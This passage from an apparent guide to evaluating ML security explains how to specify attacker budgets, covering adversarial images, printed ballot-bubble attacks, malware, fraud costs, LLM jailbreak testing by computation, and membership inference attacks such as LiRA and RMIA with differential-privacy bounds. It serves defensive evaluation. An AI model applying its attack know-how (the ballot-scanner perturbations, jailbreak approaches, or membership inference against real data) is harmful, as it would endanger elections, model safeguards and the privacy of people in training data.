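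The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 altered images were invalid. Some had no recognisable object. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had made the image look like a different animal or vehicle.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy on the full set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify every altered image that the model got right. Demanding 95% robust accuracy at this budget would therefore require the model to correctly classify images that people can't. The team's projections of how robustness grows with model size and training data also level off at about 90%, though the match may be partly coincidental.

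Removing the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The corrected score is probably too high, because the raters looked only at images the model had failed on. Any unrecognisable images among its 7,371 successes still count as successes. Three raters from the team that built the model are also too weak a basis for a new standard, as the team acknowledged when it put some of the images into a public quiz. RobustBench's April 2026 list still used the score over all 10,000 images.

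The model fails on about one in five of the valid images, so invalid images explain only part of its weakness. Testers also can't avoid invalid images by choosing one safe ε for every model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so a budget that keeps the original labels correct for a weak model might make some of them wrong for a strong one. The remedy is to show a sample of the successful attacks to people who haven't seen the originals, and report how many people still give the original label.

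For the border gate, requiring that the correct answer stay the same sets no limit on the perturbation, because the answer depends on who is standing in front of the camera, and even a perfect mask doesn't change that. Malicious software likewise stays malicious however its author disguises it. In both cases, the limit has to come from what the attacker can do or is willing to pay for.

### What the attacker can physically do

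For example, many American voters fill in small ovals, called bubbles, on a paper ballot, and a scanner detects which ones are marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) imagined a corrupt or hacked ballot printer that adds a faint pattern to a blank bubble so that the scanner reads it as a vote. They assumed that the attacker knows the scanner's classification model, because the latest federal guidelines would require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks.

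They trained six models to read bubbles, from a simple linear classifier with 2,001 parameters to large networks with nearly 57 million. They then computed patterns for 500 blank bubbles and tested each model twice, on the digital files and on the same bubbles after an ordinary laser printer and an office scanner had handled them. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, the share of blank bubbles that each model still read as blank was:

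| Model | Digital file | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0% | 13.6% |
| Twins (transformer) | 0% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 (convolutional) | 0% | 96.2% |
| Small convolutional network | 0% | 100% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0% | 100% |

A laser printer can't print most shades of grey, so it imitates them with patterns of black dots. This process, called dithering, destroyed much of the attack. A budget of 16/255 in the attacker's file therefore differs from a budget of 16/255 at the model's input, and the specification has to define where the limit applies. For a physical attack, the natural choice is the point the attacker controls. The testers then put the perturbed image through the real printer, camera or scanner.

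The printed results are still upper bounds on robustness. Mahmood and colleagues computed the patterns without allowing for the printer's dots or for the noise-removal program that cleaned up each scan. For Twins, the result stayed at about 84% for budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, which is a symptom of a weak attack. An attacker who took the dots into account could do better, as could one with the finer equipment that commercial ballot printers use. The linear classifier also misread about 15% of printed blank bubbles when there was no attack.

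The 16/255 figure came from the team's visual judgment, not from physics. Patterns looked noticeable to them above about 8/255 on a screen and 16/255 on paper, but they did not run a viewer trial as Laidlaw and colleagues did. They tested common types of model rather than the software in any real voting machine, so the results don't show whether a particular election was vulnerable.

### How often the attack has to work

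The ballot study also calculated how often the attack must succeed. For example, if a two-candidate race has a margin of two percentage points and 12% of voters leave the contest blank, as they did on average in Nevada's state legislative races in 2020, the candidates have 45% and 43% of all ballots. The printer puts the pattern in the trailing candidate's bubble on every ballot, and the scanner misreads that bubble at a rate s.

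On a ballot that the voter left blank, each success adds a vote for the trailing candidate. On a ballot for the leader, the scanner sees two votes and hands the ballot back. Suppose that 30% of those voters submit it anyway, so that it counts for neither candidate. The trailing candidate gains 0.12s and the leader loses 0.45 × 0.3 × s. The result flips when the two effects together exceed the margin:

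s > 0.02 / (0.12 + 0.45 × 0.3) ≈ 7.8%

Mahmood and colleagues use an attack success rate of 10% in their example, which is enough to change the result. Their starting shares of 41.5% and 39.5% leave 7% of the ballots unexplained, but correcting the shares doesn't change the conclusion. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy would rank far above anything on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, yet the wrong candidate could still win this election if it were used. Of the models in the table, ResNet-20, with an attack success rate of 3.8%, would pass for a two-point margin but fail in a race decided by less than about one point.

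This calculation uses the votes to determine the attack success rate that the owner can tolerate. It does not affect ε, because how far the attacker can alter a bubble depends on printers and people's eyesight. An owner who confused the two would shrink the budget for an important election, which would make the test easier when it should be harder.

Other things besides the margin matter in practice. A very high success rate would cause many ballots to be returned and arouse suspicion, and a hand audit could reveal that the reported winner was wrong. These safeguards are good reasons to accept some risk from the scanner, provided somebody carries them out.

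### Programs that must still run

For software, the limit on changes is functional rather than physical. An attacker can alter a malicious program in any way that leaves it able to run and do its harm. The distance between the original and altered files is a poor measure of this limit, because changing one byte can break a program, while adding a megabyte of unused code may leave it working.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a different kind of specification in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020). It defines the transformations available to the attacker, the behaviour that must survive, how plausible the result must look to a human inspector, and which clean-up steps the changes must withstand, such as the removal of code that can never run. Testers can check much of this by running the altered program in isolation and comparing its behaviour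 with the original's.

The approach also prevents the common mistake of counting impossible attacks as successes. Malware classifiers often work from a list of features, such as which system functions a program calls. An attack that changes only the list may switch off one feature and switch on another in a combination that no working program could have. A limit on the number of changed features may also rule out attacks that are easy to carry out, because adding one real piece of code usually changes several features at once.

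### What the attacker can afford

A row in a bank's database has no appearance to preserve. It may combine an account's age, a country, an email provider and a payment amount, and no sensible distance adds days to countries. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure changes by what they cost the attacker instead. If c(x, z) is the cost of turning record x into record z, the budget is the set of all feasible records with

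c(x, z) ≤ B

where B is the most that the attacker will spend. Alternatively, the tester can compare the cost with the gain and allow any change that leaves the attacker with a profit.

Suppose a fraudster hopes to make $200 from a stolen card. A new email address is free, an account that is already two years old costs $30 on the black market, and a connection that appears to come from the cardholder's city costs $5. The fraudster can afford all three. Reducing the payment to $20 would also make it look less suspicious, but it would remove most of the gain. A cost budget takes account of this, while a limit on the number of changed fields treats the four changes as equal. (The prices are invented.)

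The cost of a change can also depend on its direction. An attacker can switch from a two-year-old account to a new one today, but can't make a new account two years old by tomorrow, even though the difference in age is the same. A good cost model therefore assigns zero cost to some changes and rules out others.

Reliable prices are hard to find because they vary between criminals and change over time, and an attacker motivated by revenge or politics may not expect a profit. An attack may also be reusable. For example, blank bubbles on a ballot are meant to be identical, so one successful pattern can work on every ballot in the print run. The tester should count the cost of developing an attack separately from the cost of using it, since only the cost of use rises with the number of victims. An owner who isn't sure of the prices can report results at several budgets, as a robustness curve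 does for ε.

### Do attackers make small changes at all?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which is that attackers rarely have a reason to restrict themselves to small changes, even if such attacks are possible. The researchers looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would need an altered input that nobody can tell from the original, and found no compelling one. Most attackers can choose their own starting point or make obvious changes. For example, a person who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

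Real attacks are consistent with this. The phishing pages described earlier, with their cropped, masked and blurred images, come from a 2022 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. The title claims more than those pages can prove, because the sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about and would have excluded any that fooled it completely. Still, the pages show that attackers with money at stake were having some success with simple tricks, which a test suite would miss if it left out blurring and cropping as unsophisticated.

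The usual reply is that small-change tests were never meant to imitate criminals. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) say that a budget can represent real limits on the attacker and can also keep the test from being impossible to pass. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, agree with Carlini and colleagues that passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for security, and add that these tests let researchers compare methods numerically.

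Passing the small-change test is "necessary" only if the real attacker can make every small change the test allows. Worst-case accuracy against that attacker then can't be higher than accuracy in the test, so a failure is a real warning. This applies to someone who uploads a digital passport photograph, but not to a traveller at the gate, who can't adjust individual pixels of the camera's image. A gate might fail the pixel test and still withstand every disguise a traveller could wear, but evaluators shouldn't assume so without testing the disguises.

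The objection is therefore much stronger against using 8/255 to estimate security than against using it to compare training methods. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to say which of these purposes their work serves. Owners could ask the same of suppliers, who often cite standard benchmark scores in sales brochures as evidence of protection.

### Patches and attempts

Area is the natural unit when attackers can place an object in the scene. Under a patch budget, the attacker can set every pixel inside a region to any value but cannot change the rest of the image. The specification gives the region's size, shape and allowed positions. Mahmood and colleagues describe earlier work on printed spectacles that covered about 6% of a 224×224 face image. That is roughly 3,000 pixels, or 9,000 brightness values, each able to change by its full range. An L∞ budget large enough to permit this would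 also let the attacker replace the whole image.

A limit set as a percentage of the image is easy to program but can mislead in a physical test. If the camera doesn't zoom or crop, doubling the distance to a sign shrinks the sign and any sticker on it to about a quarter of their previous area in the image. A limit in centimetres, with a stated range of distances, describes the attacker better and lets the tester calculate the limit in pixels for each image. Armory, a suite of test scenarios described in a later section, sets patch and noise limits separately for each scenario.

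Black-box attackers have a different constraint, the number of queries they can make. This is a useful unit for the budget because the system's owner can enforce it. A gate can call an officer after three failed attempts, and an online service can block an account after a hundred. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3% for three attempts and nearly 100% for a thousand. Attackers who learn from each reply will do better than this, especially if the system returns a similarity score instead of "open" or "closed".

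A query limit protects less if the attacker can open a hundred accounts, or practise on a copy of the model or a substitute. The specification should count queries to the live system separately from queries to copies or substitutes, and should not limit the latter unless the owner has good reason to think no copy exists.

### Why language models have no agreed distance

Testers of large language models mostly want to know whether an attacker can make a model produce material that its developer has forbidden, which is called a jailbreak. An image classifier's right answer depends on the input, and a small budget is a rough way of keeping that answer the same. Replacing a cat with a dog, for example, is not an attack, because it changes the right answer. Rando and colleagues point out that a rule against ever producing certain material applies whatever the input is. A jailbreak attacker has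 no original text to stay close to, so a budget that limits distance from an original is not relevant.

Text also lacks a convenient measure of similarity. Edit distance counts changed characters or words, but adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete paraphrase may preserve it. Schwinn and colleagues report that studies of language models usually allow any text as input. Some researchers have begun to require that an attack read naturally or evade a filter, which limits its style but not its content.

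Even a successful attack is hard to define. If an attacker supplies forbidden text and asks the model to repeat it, the output breaks the rule but gives the attacker nothing new. Rando and colleagues note that there is no universal standard for ruling out such trivial cases. Attackers who have a model's parameters can also retrain it. Allowing this in a test of an image classifier would make the test pointless.

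Without a distance measure, testers also lose the check that an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues observed in 2025 that unrestricted attacks on language models often failed unless people put considerable work into them. A low success rate could therefore mean a strong model or a weak attack, and the tester had no simple way to tell which. In 2026, Rando and colleagues found that the best attacks still often came from human experts rather than automated search.

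They also discuss the opposing view that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could define a bounded version of the problem, such as attacks that may add only a fixed number of words, but they have mostly chosen not to. Both position papers recommend more work on narrow problems with measurable answers. That seems right for research, which aims to find out which defences work. But if anyone can type into a product and it doesn't enforce a word limit, a budget that assumes one would not describe any real attacker.

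The difficulty comes from the task, not the type of model. If a company uses a language model to sort spam from legitimate email, the right answer again depends on the input. The sender has a message to get across, so the tester can ask which rewordings preserve it.

### Computation as a budget

Most jailbreak studies have no distance to limit, so they report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that this measure hides the attacker's effort. If a test allows ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% both for a model that fails on the first attempt and for one that fails only on the tenth. Attempts also take different amounts of computation, because one kind of attack may need a single reply from the model while another runs the model more than a hundred times to choose its next wording.

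Their unit is the floating-point operation, one arithmetic step in a computer. For a model with N parameters that processes L pieces of text, one run takes about 2NL operations, and computing a gradient takes about 4NL more. They add up the operations used by the target model, any second model that helps write the attack, and a third model that judges whether the reply breaks the rules. Plotting the success rate against this total gives a curve much like the robustness curve for images, with computation in place of ε.

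The table shows results for the final version of Tulu 3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on a benchmark of 200 forbidden requests. The middle column gives the average computation per request at which the attack reached a 50% success rate.

| Type of attack | Trillions of operations | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over the wording | 504 | 54% |
| Rewriting by a second language model | 72 | 79% |
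| Stock disguises for the request | 26 | 90% |

The attack that needed the least computation was also the most successful, and the most technical one needed about 20 times as much to reach the same point. This resembles the phishing evidence and is a reason not to test only with sophisticated methods. Testing with one type of attack also doesn't replace testing with the others. Extra safety training for Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model, cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of gradient search from 36% to 67%.

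A tester who knows the hardware and its price can convert operations into energy, time or money. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor to run the gradient search on 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took roughly 9 to 18 seconds. A 20-fold increase will not stop a determined attacker if the attack still takes only three minutes of rented computing. The operation count is therefore better for ranking attacks and models than for showing that a model is safe to release.

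Some of the measured differences between models arise because a larger model uses more operations per reply, so attacking it takes more computation even if the number of attempts stays the same. When the target runs on a company's servers, the company does that computing, and the attacker pays the advertised price or uses a free account. The operation count also leaves out human labour, which is a serious gap if experts find the best attacks. A budget in money can include an expert's wages along with the computing bill.

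A usable limit for a language model therefore combines several units. It might allow 200 conversations of up to 20 turns each, $1,000 of computing and two days of an experienced tester's time, and state whether the tester has the model's parameters. These numbers are illustrative, and the owner would have to justify each one by what an attacker could gain from the forbidden material.

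## Membership inference: specifying the attack and the tolerable leak

A perturbation budget doesn't limit an attacker who wants to learn about the people in a model's training data, because this attacker doesn't have to alter any input. They can submit an ordinary photograph and see how confident the model is. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, and in membership inference the attacker uses this difference to judge whether a particular record was in the training data.

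How much harm membership inference does depends on the dataset. If the border gate's supplier trained its model on publicity photographs of actors, an attacker who learns that one of them was in the training data does little harm. If the supplier used photographs from asylum applications, a correct guess reveals that somebody applied for asylum. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part can indicate that a person has the disease.

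### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the data:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, they pick a record at random from the training set. On tails, they draw a fresh record from the population.
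3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell. They also know the size of the training set and what the population looks like.

The attacker's advantage is

advantage = 2 × Pr(correct guess) − 1 = TPR − FPR

where the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect knowledge gives 1. An attacker who finds 30% of members and accuses 10% of non-members has an advantage of 0.2, and is right 60% of the time.

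Members and non-members have to come from the same population, so that a record alone gives no clue about whether it was a member and any advantage the attacker has must come from the model. Many tests of language models have broken this rule.

The simplest attack calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, since training reduces the loss on training records. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, and the attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most accurate, only 48% were members. Some images are so easy that the model has a low loss on them whether or not it was trained on them.

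### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, it classifies 50.5% of members and 50% of non-members correctly, for an overall accuracy of 50.25%. An attack with a 50.25% chance of being right on each record has the same accuracy but can't make a believable accusation against anyone. Carlini and colleagues use a similar pair of attacks to argue that privacy tests should measure confident accusations, because a few people whose membership is certain have lost their privacy however well the model protects everyone else.

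The area under the curve (AUC), another common summary, has the same weakness. It is the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It averages over every threshold, including those at which the attacker would wrongly label half of all non-members as members.

The alternative is to report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The attack scores every record, and the tester sets the threshold so that only 0.1% of non-members score above it, then measures the share of members above it. At that setting, the loss attack finds 0% of members.

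The test needs enough non-members to measure the chosen false-positive rate reliably. With 1,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% allows one false positive. Some papers also report results at 0.001%, but CIFAR-10 tests usually have 25,000 to 30,000 non-members per model, so that rate allows no false positives. A few unusual images can then change the result considerably.

### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

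Some records are easier for the model than others. To account for this, the attacker needs to know how the model would treat the same record with and without it in the training data. The attacker can estimate this using shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on similar data, knowing which records went into each one. Shokri and colleagues introduced them in 2017 to generate examples for training a second network to recognise members.

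The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, from Carlini and colleagues uses shadow models to build a separate test for each record:

1. Train many shadow models, 256 in most of their experiments, on random halves of a pool of data. Each record is then in the training data of half the models.
2. For the record in question, collect the confidence p that each shadow model gives to the correct class, and convert it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
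3. Work out the mean and variance of φ for the models that trained on the record, and again for those that didn't. This gives two bell curves.
4. Query the target model and compute its φ for the same record.
5. Divide the height of the "member" curve at that value by the height of the "non-member" curve, and call the record a member if the ratio is above a threshold.

Suppose the target is 99.7% confident about a photograph, which makes φ about 5.8. If shadow models average 6 with the photograph in their training data and 3 without it, each with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 49, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easier photograph, the averages might be 6 and 5.8. The ratio is then 0.98, and the same 99.7% confidence tells the attacker nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

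Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri's shadow models | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Attack on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

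The outlier attack gives confident predictions only for unusual records. It has the worst accuracy in the table, but at the low false-positive rate it finds far more members than the loss threshold or Shokri's method.

Training the shadow models takes most of LiRA's computing time. Each CIFAR model took six minutes, so 256 of them took about 26 hours, but the attacker can reuse them for every record in the pool. For a record added later, the full attack needs new models trained on data that includes it. An "offline" version avoids this by using only models that never trained on the record, and tests whether the target model's confidence is surprisingly high for a non-member.

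### RMIA and smaller computing budgets

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, 2023) designed RMIA for attackers who can train only a few shadow models, called "reference models" in the paper. RMIA compares the record with other people's records instead of estimating two full curves for it.

For a record x, the attacker divides the target's confidence in the correct class by the average confidence of the reference models. If the target gives 0.9 and the references average 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. The attacker then computes the same ratio for a large sample of records z from the general population. The score is the share of these for which

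ratio(x) / ratio(z) ≥ γ

where γ is at least 1. If x passes this comparison against 97% of the sample, its score is 0.97, and the attacker calls it a member if the score reaches a threshold β. When γ is 1, the expected false-positive rate is 1 − β, so a threshold of 0.999 should produce about one false accusation per 1,000 non-members.

With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA found 1.19% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, against 0.48% for offline LiRA. With four models, RMIA found 2.91% and the full version of LiRA found 1.38%. With 254 models, RMIA found 4.31% and LiRA 3.39%, and on CIFAR-100 the gap was well within the variation between target models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also got much weaker results from offline LiRA than its inventors had published, despite using the inventors' code.

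RMIA is a sensible choice for a tester with a small budget. A tester with a large budget is safer running both attacks than relying on the published ranking. Jebreel and Sánchez cite evidence that LiRA performs better with more than 128 shadow models, and it has also done better in tests on language models.

### How often an accusation is right

Because most people were never in the training data, an attack with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% can still be wrong about most of the people it flags as members. Suppose 100 of 10,000 travellers were in the data, and an attack has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 10% and an FPR of 1%. It correctly flags 10 members and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900 travellers, so only 9% of those it flags are members. With an FPR of 0.1% and the same TPR, about half would be members.

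If π is the share of members among the people the attacker considers, called the prior, the share of correct accusations is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Jebreel and Sánchez used this formula to re-examine LiRA under less favourable conditions. They first trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with more varied data augmentation and other standard methods of preventing overfitting. They then also tried starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The loss ratio in the table is the average test loss divided by the average training loss.

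| Training | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA study | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| More careful | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| More careful, from an ImageNet network | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

Better training made the model more accurate and cut the leak by a factor of 20. The original model was only about six points less accurate on test images than on training images, so the accuracy gap gave little warning of the leak, but the loss ratio of 71 was a warning sign. The test covered only the CIFAR-10 images, so it didn't measure how much the final model leaks about the ImageNet pictures, which an owner using a downloaded network may also need to know.

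The ratio is a useful early warning but can't replace an attack. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training method whose models fit their training data no more closely than normal but still reveal who was in it.

Jebreel and Sánchez also made the attacker set the threshold using shadow models alone, since a real attacker doesn't know the target's members. For the carefully trained CIFAR-10 model, the attacker aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. As a result, an average of 90.9% of accusations were right with a prior of 10%, and 66.5% with a prior of 1%. The results varied widely between target models, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points at the 1% prior.

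They argue that at such levels an accused person can plausibly deny having been in the data. This is reasonable for evidence in court, but a blackmailer or an insurer may act on a two-in-three chance, so the owner should decide how much suspicion would be enough to cause harm.

### What the specification must fix

The tester should first specify which outputs the attacker can see. LiRA works best with the model's confidence in every class, but a traveller sees only whether the gate has opened. An engineer at the supplier can also see the parameters, though this helps less than it would in an evasion attack. Jebreel and Sánchez report that seeing a model's internals adds only marginal gains, since the loss on a record is the strongest sign of membership. A tester can therefore start with an attacker who sees full confidence scores.

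The attacker also needs data for the shadow models. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, it made no difference whether this data overlapped with the target's training set, but data from another source lowered the true-positive rate. Guessing the wrong network architecture lowered the rate only slightly. Against a ResNet-34 target, the attack found 5% of members when the shadow models used the same architecture and 4% when they used a related one. A wrong guess about how the developers had altered their training images had the largest effect.

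Owners shouldn't assume attackers lack the skill to make these choices. In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had a language-model agent choose the shadow data, network design and training settings for attacks on 20 small services. Its membership guesses were on average 1% less accurate than a human expert's, and each run cost about $0.63. The agent and the expert both used simpler attacks than LiRA, and the agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

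The number of shadow models can change the result more than the choice of attack. LiRA weakens quickly below 64 models, although using one shared variance for all records helps. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, found that the evaluation can also overstate the attack's success. When each shadow model trains on half of the same fixed pool, the models are too similar, and the measured variance can be half of what it should be. The two bell curves then look narrower and easier to tell apart than they are. If all the variation came from the choice of training data, a true AUC of 0.70 would appear as 0.77. Other randomness in training makes the real error smaller, and the paper provides a correction.

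The choice of records to test also matters. According to Jälkö and colleagues, *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes an attack with an average TPR of 4% at a 0.1% FPR, but a TPR of 99.9% for an individual record. Unusual records are most at risk. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 randomly labeled images to CIFAR-10, these images were much easier to detect than normal ones. For the gate, the supplier should separately test the records of people who are rare in its data and any photographs it suspects are mislabeled.

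Identifying these records reliably takes repeated training runs. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records flagged at a very low FPR changed a lot when they repeated the training, while the ranking of records by risk was more stable. A supplier who removed only the people flagged in a single run would probably miss others who were just as exposed.

### Audit mode and attack mode

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of setting an attack's thresholds. In audit mode, the tester knows who the members are and chooses the thresholds that work best, to estimate the worst case for a given attack. In attack mode, the tester must set the thresholds using separate data and shadow models, to estimate what an outsider could achieve.

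The table shows their results for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The class-threshold attack compares a measure of the model's confidence with a separate threshold for each class. The quantile attack trains another model to predict how confident the target would be about a record if that record were a non-member.

| Attack | Accuracy, audit mode | Accuracy, attack mode | TPR at 0.1% FPR, audit mode |
|---|---|---|---|
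| LiRA | 74.2% | 67.5% | 2.5% |
| RMIA | 75.3% | 74.3% | 9.4% |
| Class thresholds | 82.0% | 80.3% | 8.9% |
| Quantile | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0.2% |

Chen and colleagues recommend the quantile attack for attack mode because its accuracy barely changes. But it finds almost no members at a low false-positive rate, so it would be a poor choice for an owner worried about an attacker confidently identifying members. RMIA is less accurate but finds about 40 times as many members at that rate.

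LiRA probably did poorly because the study used only five shadow models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 and found 27.6% of members on the same dataset, though against a different target model. Against one model in the study, LiRA was also less accurate in audit mode (50.0%) than in attack mode (54.2%), which shouldn't happen if the audit thresholds were the best available. The study's figures are better evidence that the mode and metric can change the ranking than of which attack is strongest.

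A specification should normally base the pass mark on audit-mode results, for the same reason that robustness tests assume an attacker who knows the defence. Attack-mode results can accompany them as an estimate of the current risk.

### The limit set by differential privacy

Attacks find only a lower bound on the leak, because a better attack may come along. Differential privacy provides an upper bound. A training algorithm A satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set Y of possible models,

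Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y] + δ

Yeom and colleagues use the version of differential privacy with δ = 0. This ε limits the influence of one record and is unrelated to the perturbation budget. Developers usually enforce the limit by capping how much each record can change the model at every training step and adding random noise.

The bound on attacks follows directly. Let Y be all the models that would lead the attacker to call a certain record a member. The probability of getting such a model is the TPR if the record was in the training data, and the FPR if it wasn't. Therefore

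TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" gives another limit, which matters when ε is large:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ)

No attack can exceed either limit, whatever method it uses and however much computing power it has. The table lists both limits for δ = 0. The last column shows the largest share of accusations that can be correct, at any threshold, if 1% of the people under suspicion are members.

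| ε | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest share of correct accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker's claim that a record was in the training data is hardly more reliable than a guess from the prior, whereas at ε = 8 an attacker could identify almost everyone in the training data without violating the guarantee.

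Average accuracy hides this protection too. Yeom and colleagues prove that the advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1, but at ε = 1 that bound is 1.72, which doesn't constrain the advantage because it never exceeds 1. Combining the two TPR limits gives a tighter bound of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1. An attacker could therefore be right 73% of the time on a balanced test but find at most 0.27% of members at a 0.1% FPR.

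Developers often prefer larger values of ε because adding less noise keeps the model more accurate. Jebreel and Sánchez call a budget meaningful only up to ε = 1, and say that the loss of accuracy and the extra computing have limited the method's use. One argument for larger values is that the bound assumes the worst possible attacker. Carlini and colleagues also had preliminary evidence that even guarantees too weak to be meaningful in theory might stop LiRA at low false-positive rates. An owner who accepts ε = 8 for these reasons is relying on results from known attacks rather than on the proof, and should say so in the specification.

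### Choosing the tolerable leak

The owner can work backwards from the accusation that would do harm. Suppose 1% of the people an attacker might suspect are in the training data, and the owner wants no more than 10% of accusations to be right. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

TPR / FPR ≤ (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 11

At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack may therefore find at most 1.1% of members. Of the three CIFAR-10 models that Jebreel and Sánchez trained, only the one that started from a network pretrained on ImageNet would pass, and that result is an average over all records. A guarantee for every record would require an ε of at most 2.4, the natural logarithm of 11.

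The prior needs as much thought as the limit. An attacker who already knows that someone applied for asylum in a certain year might start from a prior of 30%. With the same TPR and FPR, 83% of accusations would then be correct.

An evaluator needs to check a supplier's value of ε before comparing it with such a limit. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) treats ε as only one part of a guarantee. The evaluator also has to ask what unit of data the guarantee protects, whether the software implements the method correctly, and who can access the original data.

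The strength of a privacy guarantee can depend heavily on the unit it protects. If a supplier protects single photographs with ε = 1 and a traveller has ten in the dataset, the guarantee for that traveller may be as weak as ε = 10. To define datasets that "differ in one record", some suppliers remove a record and others replace one. A guarantee of ε for removal may be only 2ε for replacement.

### Checking a claimed ε by attack

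Read in reverse, the bound on the TPR becomes a test of the supplier's claim. If an attack achieves a certain TPR and FPR, then

ε ≥ log((TPR − δ) / FPR)

A result above the claimed value proves that something is wrong, such as a bug in the code or a mistake in the calculation. Because a weak attack can miss such errors, a result below the claimed value is little evidence that the claim is correct.

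The auditor also has to allow for chance. Suppose a supplier claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ. An auditor trains 1,000 models with a chosen record and 1,000 without it, and the attack identifies the record as a member for 20 of the models trained with it and one of those trained without it. The TPR is 2% and the FPR is 0.1%, which suggests that ε is at least 3. But at 95% confidence, the TPR could be as low as 1.2% and the FPR as high as 0.56%, which implies only that ε is at least 0.8 and so doesn't refute the claim. With the same rates and 100 times as many models, the lower bound would be about 2.75, which would refute it, but few auditors can afford to train 200,000 models.

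To reduce the computation an audit needs, auditors have tried planting "canaries", made-up records that should be especially easy to detect. They have also tried training a single model, randomly including or leaving out each of many canaries, and counting how many the attack identifies. Jälkö and colleagues cite evidence that there is a fundamental limit to how reliable these one-run audits can be. They add that real records may be more or less vulnerable than the canaries.

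An owner should be wary of a supplier who names the method but not the value of ε. Chen and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 model trained with the usual noise-adding algorithm but did not give its ε. The class-threshold attack was still about 70% accurate and found 3% of members at a 0.1% FPR. Taken at face value, those last two rates would put ε at 3.4 or more. The model was 95.7% accurate on its training data and 67.7% on test data, which suggests that the noise was slight.

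### Membership tests on language models

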